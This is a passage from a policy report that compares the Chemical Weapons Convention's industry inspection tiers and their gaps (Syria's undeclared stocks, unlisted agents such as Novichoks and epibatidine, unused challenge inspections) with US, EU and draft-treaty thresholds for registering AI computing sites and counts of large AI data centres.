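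Both arguments depend on whether one compares the number of inspections or each site's chance of being inspected. In 2024 an inspectable Schedule 2 site was about six times as likely to be inspected as an inspectable OCPF. Schedule 3 sites are supposed to pose more risk than OCPFs, but they were slightly less likely to be inspected.

The Executive Council's 2011 guideline on stable numbers roughly preserved the balance between tiers without requiring states to decide which balance was right.

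### Repeat visits and the shrinking pool

Nobody had to choose between first and repeat visits while most countries still had many uninspected plants. Repeat visits rose from 5% of OCPF inspections in 2011 to 20% in 2014. This increase helped inspectors return to countries with only one or two plants, but it also preceded the complaints that they visited the same sites too often.

The choice is becoming harder because it increasingly determines which countries are inspected most. Most countries are running out of uninspected plants, while four or five will still have many for years. Giving priority to uninspected plants now means sending most inspectors to those four or five countries. If inspections are spread widely instead, inspectors will return to plants elsewhere, including some that make methanol or fertiliser, while pesticide plants in the large countries remain uninspected.

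The treaty's limit of 20 inspections per country per year makes many repeat visits almost unavoidable. Four or five countries can together receive at most 80 to 100 inspections a year, including Schedule 3 inspections. If the uninspected plants elsewhere ran out and the Secretariat still carried out 137 OCPF inspections a year, at least 37 to 57 of them (27% to 42%) would be repeat visits. At 169 inspections a year, the share would be at least 41% to 53%. The other countries will still have some uninspected sites as new plants open, but the share of repeat visits can hardly stay at 20% for long.

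The Secretariat could raise that share on its own authority, but not the ceiling, which the Verification Annex sets. The countries that benefit from the ceiling have little reason to give it up.

### A failure to agree, or a way round one?

The interim method could be called a failure. The treaty required states to settle the basis for their proposals in its third year, and more than two decades later they still have not. States receive reports on a formula they never adopted. The Secretariat criticized the formula's targeting but kept using it until at least its 2023 report.

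The number of OCPF inspections nevertheless rose from 125 in 2009 to 169 in 2014 without agreement on a permanent method. The Director-General can review the share of repeat visits and the division among pools every year, and has used that freedom. If states had made the first method permanent, they might have had to renegotiate the treaty's guidance to end equal odds for every country.

Calling the current method "interim" also makes it easier to accept, because a government can accept this year's draw and still maintain that the treaty entitles it to nominate sites. Under Article VIII, the Conference may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, so a large enough group of states could impose a permanent method. But the system relies on every government to find its own plants and declare them accurately, and a government that had lost such a vote might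 put less effort into both.

On balance, the method seems a workable way around the deadlock, at least for technical problems. The Secretariat could redesign the pools and update the product groups because neither change shifted inspections from one country to another. It has made much less progress on improvements that would do so. For instance, ranking all the world's plants in a single list would probably send inspectors to more relevant sites, but it would also change how many inspections each country received, and only the states themselves can give that kind of change political backing.

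### How many inspections there should be

States find it easier to agree on the total number of inspections than on how to distribute them. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and 200 in 2024. The entire reduction was in the two tiers where it selects sites by lottery.

| Tier | Budgeted for 2015 | Carried out in 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
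| Schedule 2 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 | −9 |
| OCPF | 169 | 137 | −32 |
| All | 241 | 200 | −41 |

If the OPCW returned to 241 inspections and divided them as it used to, most of the added inspections would therefore be at OCPFs. A growing share of those added inspections would be repeat visits as more countries run out of uninspected plants.

In November 2025 the Conference approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India had wanted 241 in both years. That October, its delegation to the OPCW argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organisation could afford 241 without increasing its budget in cash terms, and that 210 went against a 2023 Conference decision. In its statement to the November Conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the delegation accepted 210 for 2026 but urged the Secretariat to carry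 out all 241 in 2027, which it called a restoration of the earlier level.

The UK also welcomed the planned return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, which called industry verification a cornerstone of the treaty. It repeated its support in March 2026, when it also asked for more regular-budget money for the OPCW's work in Syria. Neither India's statements nor the UK's March 2026 statement specified which tiers or countries should receive the extra visits, so governments that disagree about selection can support the same total.

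The budget partly supports India's argument about cost. Verification spending was to rise by 3%, from €33.2 million in 2026 to €34.2 million in 2027, while the number of inspections was to rise by 15%. Even if the extra inspections accounted for the whole increase, they would cost only about €31,000 each. The total budget was to fall from €82.9 million to €82.0 million, but only because the 2026 figure included about €2.2 million for special funds. Without those funds, spending was to rise by 1.6%.

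India also suggested a reserve, funded from late contributions and other income left over from 2024, in case money ran short in 2027. The Conference expected to use the same money to keep states' contributions level. It set the 2027 budget only provisionally, pending a review in 2026, and called on 32 States Parties to pay their arrears.

The OPCW's Executive Council took a decision on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's papers. Within weeks, unpaid contributions had put the plans for 2027 in doubt. Deutsch (2026) reported on 23 November, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget for the year, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The shortfall was about €20 million, equal to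 60% of the year's verification budget.

The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference the same day that she had ordered all units of the Secretariat to suspend operational activity from 1 December while they revised their plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that operations might stop from 1 January. The suspension presumably covers routine industry inspections. According to Deutsch, the OPCW may even have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, and a first or second visit to a dye factory is unlikely to take priority over that work for whatever money arrives.

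## What do the chemical tiers fail to catch?

The tiers can't catch a site that a government hides, a poison that isn't on the Schedules, or a versatile plant that makes too little to declare. Defenders of the system reply that routine inspections are meant to deter the misuse of declared factories, and challenge inspections are meant to find secret programmes. The OPCW similarly describes industry verification as a check that declared work with scheduled chemicals serves only permitted purposes. This reply is good for hidden weapons sites but much weaker for small civilian plants.

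### Sites that a government never declares

Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, less than two months after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared a weapons programme with more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared agents.

The Technical Secretariat could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. From April 2014, a special team held 27 rounds of consultations with the Syrian authorities, interviewed people from the programme and took samples. As a result, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. Omissions on that scale are unlikely to be clerical errors,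 and the OPCW has since concluded that the former government was trying to mislead it.

Even after the amendments, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised since 2014 were unresolved in March 2026. These 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* gives the same count for 29 June.

Repeated visits to a known site didn't always resolve questions about it. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, part of a government research centre that the Secretariat was supposed to inspect twice a year. Six years and eight rounds of inspections later, Syria had still not provided enough information to close the matter.

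Much more came to light after Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several of these places. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration again in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

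A complete account may never exist, even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he didn't believe a 100% accurate declaration was possible.

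The penalty for the false declaration came slowly and was fairly mild. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to correct it in July 2020, and the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in April 2021. The Council restored those rights in July 2026 with the 19 issues still open. Abdulghany explains that the Conference had created an exception that let the Council consider the new government's progress.

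Syria's omissions do not show that the industrial thresholds are too high, because they were from the declaration of weapons that every new State Party must make, not from the yearly reports on industry. Different tonnage figures would not have changed what Assad's officials chose to leave out. Thresholds sort only the sites that a state reports, so a hidden plant stays off the register whether it makes a kilogram or 1,000 tonnes a year.

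The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for Syria, since nobody expected declarations of phosgene production to reveal aerial bombs, but less convincing for an ordinary factory that a government fails to declare. Trade reports can help reveal such a factory, because an exporting country may report a shipment of precursors that the importer conceals, but a factory that makes its own precursors has no such shipments to report.

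### Chemicals that are on no list

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed their existence in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the same month negotiators finished the text of the Convention. He published chemical structures in a memoir in 2008. But the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, said in its report for the 2013 Review Conference that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

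Governments had a reason to keep quiet, because putting a chemical on a Schedule means publishing its structure or that of its family, which could help someone make it. In a 2009 cable, later leaked, the State Department told American diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book.

Silence about Novichoks became pointless in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed others. The Conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. They were the first change to the Schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. The adoption came 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, 11 years after his book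 and 20 months after the Salisbury attack.

Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal both before and after the change, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. The change affected the duty to report. A Novichok had previously counted as a PSF chemical because it was an unlisted compound of phosphorus and fluorine, so a plant that made one for a permitted purpose had to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year. The threshold is now at most 100 g, which is 1/300,000 of the old one.

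The longer list proved incomplete within months. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill in August 2020, and the OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine. The agent was similar in structure to the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden reported that Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with the frog toxin epibatidine. They based this on samples from his remains. Russia responded to the allegation in a series of diplomatic notes. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Researchers have made it synthetically since the 1990s. They hoped it would lead to new painkillers, but gave up on that because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one.

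The toxin epibatidine is not on any of the Schedules, which list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. It also contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, so it falls in the same tier as ordinary unlisted organic chemicals such as methanol. Its declaration threshold is therefore 200 tonnes a year, even though it has almost no commercial use.

Adding it to Schedule 1 would help only a little. A laboratory that made less than 100 g for medical research would still have nothing to declare, and a government that wanted a few doses for an assassination would not report them at any threshold. Low thresholds are useful against the gradual build-up of a stockpile, which an assassination doesn't require.

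In practice, the most common gap is chlorine. It is on no Schedule, and the tier for unlisted organic chemicals doesn't cover it because it contains no carbon, so no industrial tier applies to it at any tonnage. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria identified 20 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. Chlorine accounted for 14 of them, sulfur mustard for three and sarin for three.

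Omitting chlorine is easier to defend than the long delay in listing Novichoks, because chlorine is so widely available that a list of its producers would do little to identify who might misuse it. A new nerve agent has hardly any legitimate makers, so listing it costs industry almost nothing and gives inspectors something definite to look for. Until states list an agent, it falls outside the inspectors' check for Schedule 1 chemicals, even at a declared factory, where routine inspections are supposed to deter misuse.

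### Plants below the tonnage

The tier for unlisted chemicals exists because some ordinary plants could switch to making weapons, but its thresholds measure how much a plant makes. Suppose one plant makes 15 tonnes each of ten PSF chemicals, and another makes only 31 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. The first plant is probably more adaptable, but only the second has to be declared. The 30-tonne threshold applies to each chemical separately, and the first plant's total of 150 tonnes is below the 200-tonne site threshold.

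A plant can make 150 tonnes of legal products and stay off the register. That output would be significant if the plant switched to making something forbidden. The Convention lets a whole country hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which suggests that the negotiators considered anything above that a military concern.

Changes in manufacturing may widen this gap. Since at least its report for the 2008 Review Conference, the Scientific Advisory Board has followed microreactors, small units in which chemicals react as they flow through narrow channels. A site that uses them could be compact and look unlike a conventional chemical plant. According to the OPCW, the Director-General set up a working group on AI under the Board in December 2024, and the group's report covers automated and remotely operated laboratories.

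The tier can miss biological production because its definition of synthesis is unclear and because some producers are small. In 2015, the Board's working group on verification recommended that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical, which would bring fermentation and enzymes into the tier. That reading would settle which processes count, but small producers would still fall below the 200-tonne threshold. States' 2024 consultations on bio-mediated processes also covered highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, which work in such small doses that a factory can supply a large market while making far less than 200 tonnes.

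Tonnage has some value as a filter. A plant of this size would need years to produce an arsenal on the scale of Syria's, which held more than 1,300 tons of agents, so the register covers sites that could supply a war better than sites that could supply a terrorist attack. Lowering the threshold would also add harmless sites to the list, and each one would reduce the chance of a visit to the others. Inspectors already visit only about 3% of the inspectable sites in this tier each year.

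Still, the defenders' reply doesn't work here. These are open, legal businesses, and the OPCW describes the tier's facilities as ones that "may be capable of manufacturing chemical weapons-related materials". A versatile plant that makes 150 tonnes fits that description, but the deterrent doesn't apply to it because it can never be routinely inspected.

### The backstop that nobody has used

In law, a challenge inspection can address all of these gaps. Any State Party that suspects a violation can request an inspection of a site in another State Party, whether or not the site is declared and whatever it makes. The Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of 31 of its 41 members.

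Under Part X of the Verification Annex, the host country receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The host can cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to some rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in other ways.

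At the slowest pace the rules allow, challenge inspectors could enter 120 hours after the first notice, the same five days that a fertiliser plant gets before a routine visit. Unlike routine inspectors, they can spend part of that time at the perimeter, checking vehicles that leave.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by late October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, although the OPCW holds exercises to prepare for one. Governments may hesitate because an accuser might have to expose its intelligence sources, the target might retaliate with its own request, and a search that finds nothing could clear a guilty state. They also have less confrontational options. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples rather than search a site in Russia. In 2013, the Council gave the Secretariat special powers of inspection in Syria, which made a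 formal challenge there less necessary.

A tool that no state has used in 28 years probably deters less than the negotiators hoped, though it may still have some value because a government can't be sure that its rivals will never use it. The Secretariat can't make up for states' reluctance. In March 2026, after allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's Director-General said that no state had submitted a sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

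An accuser also has to know where to send the inspectors. Foreign governments had suspected Syria for years and had strong incentives to look, but inspectors reached many of the undeclared sites only after the Syrian government fell and its former weapons experts began to talk.

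## Which compute thresholds have been enacted or proposed, and what does each one measure?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 requires the owners of AI computing sites to register them for security reasons. The United States adopted such a rule in 2023 and revoked it in 2025. The laws still in force mostly apply to AI models or to the companies that develop them. The EU keeps a register of data centres, but its purpose is to save energy.

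The thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some measure the number of operations used to train a model (FLOP), while others measure the speed of a cluster (FLOP/s), the performance of exported chips, electrical power or a developer's revenue.

### Cluster speed: the US order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both clusters and models. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if it met three conditions:

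- All its machines were in a single data centre.
- Networking of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

The order didn't specify how to measure speed for its threshold, and a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Its advertised speed doubles again with "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros. A cluster would therefore need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at the 16-bit speed, 51,000 at the 8-bit speed and 25,000 at the 8-bit speed with sparsity. The owner of 60,000 H100s could have used the 16-bit speed to argue that the rule didn't apply.

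The order set the reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Of these rules, the biological threshold most resembles the Convention's Schedules, because it is a thousand times lower for a subject the government considered more dangerous.

The cluster threshold applied to cluster owners and the model threshold to developers. A cluster running at a tenth of the threshold speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days, but its owner would not have had to report it. The government would have learned of the run only from the model's developer.

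### Commerce's plan for quarterly reports

In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring regular reports. The same bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, had drafted the American rules for chemical declarations in 1999.

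The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparsity, raised the networking requirement to 300 Gbit/s and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. If a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring data centres, with a fast enough link between them, neither data centre would reach the order's threshold in 16-bit operations, but together they would exceed the proposal's. The Convention has a similar problem with plants and plant sites.

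Neither text specifies whether the networking figure applies to a single link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s links would fail the proposal's condition if the figure is per link, but would easily meet it if the figure is the total.

Owners and developers would have had to tell the bureau every quarter what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting, much as a Schedule 2 plant stays on the chemical register between batches.

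All the topics that the proposal lists for those questions concern models. They include who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how the model performed in safety tests. More topics could be added, but none of those listed is specific to the cluster, even for a company that reported only because it owned one.

The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that the new reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even with 15 companies, that is more than 330 hours each, compared with the 5.3 hours it estimated in 1999 for a declaration of unlisted organic chemicals. A compute register modeled on this would have few entries, and each would take a lot of work.

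The bureau had not made the proposal final when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

### Electrical power: the EU database and bills in Congress

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Since 2024, operators have had to report data such as energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database every year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Under a second threshold, data centres with a total rated energy input above 1 MW must use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't feasible.

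A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, so 500 kW is enough for around 400 chips. But the directive counts all computing equipment, so a bank's data centre with no AI chips has the same reporting duty as a training cluster of equal power. The database therefore shows how much electricity a site uses, but not what the site could train.

Two matching bills in the US Congress, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, would create a similar duty for AI sites alone. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. At 10 kW per server, 50 MW could power at most 40,000 H100s, and fewer once cooling is included.

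Operators would report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information. It could fine an operator whose report was six months late, basing the penalty on the size of the site and the length of the delay. The bill doesn't specify the amounts of the fines or provide extra money for the work. A 2024 version had no power threshold and would have made reporting voluntary.

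Other American bills use data centres' size or electricity consumption to decide who pays for the grid. H.R. 9340, which passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, would have state regulators consider making sites above 100 MW pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast reports that Senate Democrats blocked it. A broader energy bill passed the Senate on 19 November. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that this bill would require utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres. The government would then have electricity figures from a source other than the data centres' operators.

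None of these bills is law, and any that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. General AI legislation has made less progress. In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on such legislation was expected soon.

### Exported chips: the AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published a week before Biden left office, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It relaxed this requirement depending on the destination, the buyer and the quantity.

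The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.
- Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, which remained under strict controls.
- All other countries, whose purchases were subject to limits on quantity.

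It measured quantity in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, which removes most of the ambiguity in the 2023 order. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and the table uses that figure to convert the main limits for the third group of countries into H100s.

| What the limit applied to | TPP | H100-equivalents | Treatment |
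|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No licence needed, but the exporter had to file a certificate |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Licence required |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 | Licence required |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | No separate licences |
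| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | No separate licences |

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the government would approve licences by default until a country reached its limit and refuse them by default afterwards. The law firm predicted a "compliance nightmare" because India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips bought by approved companies did not count towards a country's limit. A country limited to 50,000 H100-equivalents could therefore have hosted two approved companies with 320,000 each by 2027. The bureau set the company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

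Companies based in the first group could apply for a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

This approval would have produced a partial register of sites. A company would have had to notify the bureau 180 days before the first chips went to a new data centre, the same notice that the Convention requires before a new Schedule 1 facility opens. The bureau would then have added the data centre to a published list, but the company could have given a corporate address instead of the site's.

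According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule would also have required exporters to get a licence for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had made the weights public.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule, although their duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct.

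### Training runs and revenue: the laws that apply to developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. The Commission's guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation. These rules have applied since August 2025.

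California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A new laboratory with a huge cluster and no revenue would therefore have only the frontier developer's duties.

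New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue test. The version the legislature passed in 2025 instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power. New York has already opened a register under the act, but it lists large developers, not their data centres. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach from the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

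### A treaty threshold of 16 chips

The lowest cluster threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. The draft would require states to place every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold is about 1/6,000 of the 2023 order's, counting 16-bit operations.

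The draft also defines a cluster more broadly, counting chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on the same job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify even if they were not connected.

A set of chips also qualifies if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Nvidia's later H200 has the same speed as an H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, so ten H200s would qualify. The memory rule is meant to prevent secret training spread across several small clusters.

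The authors chose 16 chips to fit the draft's limits on training, which fall into three bands:

| Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore enter the middle band fairly easily but would find a prohibited run impractical. The paper adds that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected, and that a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. It describes its figures as best guesses.

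By the paper's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft wouldn't ban those models, but it would prohibit anyone from training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Each state would have 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Under the Convention, states have to declare far less about plants in the lowest tier, and need not name the chemicals those plants make.

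In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the cluster threshold or the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

All declared clusters would have the same duties, whether they held 20 chips or 200,000. The authors suggest phasing in the requirement, with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. They warn that a phased introduction would give states more time to hide chips. The phases would affect only the deadline, so they are not tiers in the Convention's sense.

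Other treaty designs are less specific. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no figures for their tiers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite only one typical threshold for training runs and one for clusters.

### Which rules have tiers

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Who reports | What follows | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | Owner | Report of location and capacity | Revoked |
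| Executive Order 14110, models | Training operations | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Developer | Reports on training, security and tests | Revoked |
| Commerce proposal | Speed; training operations | 10²⁰ per second; 10²⁶ | Owner or developer | Quarterly notices, then questions | Not final when the order was revoked |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Power | 500 kW; 1 MW | Operator | Yearly energy report; use of waste heat | In force |
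| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | Power | 50 MW | Operator | Yearly environmental report | Pending |
| H.R. 9340 | Power | 100 MW | Nobody | States consider charging full grid costs | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| AI diffusion rule | Chip performance | 1,700 to 320,000 H100-equivalents | Exporter or buyer | Exemption, licence or refusal | Defunct, never enforced |
| EU AI Act | Training operations | 10²³; 10²⁵ | Developer | Documentation; risk management | In force |
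| California SB 53 | Training operations; revenue | 10²⁶; $500 million | Developer | Basic disclosure; published safety plan | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Training operations; revenue | 10²⁶; $500 million | Developer | Registration, safety plan, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Developer | Safety duties, with audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
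| Draft treaty, clusters | Speed or memory | 16 H100-equivalents | State | Monitoring in a declared facility | Proposal |
| Draft treaty, training | Training operations | 10²²; 10²⁴ | State | Approval; prohibition | Proposal |

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 add duties at a second threshold, but their tiers apply to models and developers rather than sites. The draft treaty's tiers apply to training runs. The diffusion rule had the most tiers, which applied to countries and buyers. Among the rules for sites, only the EU's energy directive adds a duty at a second threshold, and that duty concerns waste heat.

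The Convention sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, but none of the rules for sites in the table does. The American order and the bills in Congress have no routine inspections, while the draft treaty would open every declared cluster to inspectors.

Most of the current law applies to developers, so regulators learn little from it about where the chips are. Suppose a cloud company owns 150,000 H100s in California and rents them to a laboratory that trains a model using 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory has duties under SB 53, and also under the EU AI Act if it offers the model in Europe. The cloud company has no duties under either law unless it develops models itself. If the same chips were in Ireland, their operator would have to report the site to the EU's energy database, but only because of the electricity it uses.

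## How many computing sites would each threshold catch?

In June 2026, at least 25 sites had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, roughly the level at which the 2023 US executive order on AI would have required a report. Lower thresholds are much harder to assess because nobody has counted the small sites. A limit of 16 H100s, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, might catch more than 100,000 sites.

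### What the best catalogue covers

The fullest public source, Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres, listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), about three times the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cited.

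Epoch AI's staff find sites by reading news reports and permits and by searching satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and substations. They estimate a site's power from the number and type of its cooling fans, then infer which chips it probably holds from what the owner was buying at the time.

The method works best for very large sites in the United States. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it can miss buildings without visible cooling equipment, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could together hold a lot of computing power. In September, the catalogued sites ran an average of about 105,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW. The catalogue's coverage is therefore thin at every level below the American threshold.

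An older dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), included smaller systems, down to 1% of the leading system's performance. It listed 389 confirmed systems that began operating between 2019 and March 2025, but it covered only 10–20% of world capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it.

Even the catalogued sites are hard to measure. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and guesses about chips add more error. In June it estimated that Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, had 130,000 H100-equivalents. A September copy of its data, published by Globaia (2026), gives 31,885, because the site's 213,211 chips are now listed as H20s, a much slower Nvidia model. The revision moves Zhangbei from above the American threshold to less than a third of it.

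### Counts at each level

In June 2026, Epoch AI published figures for each of 56 computing sites. Of the 39 that were operating, 34 had at least 50,000 H100-equivalents and 25 had at least 100,000. The 25 largest held 6.8 million H100-equivalents in total, about a quarter of the world's AI chips by computing power.

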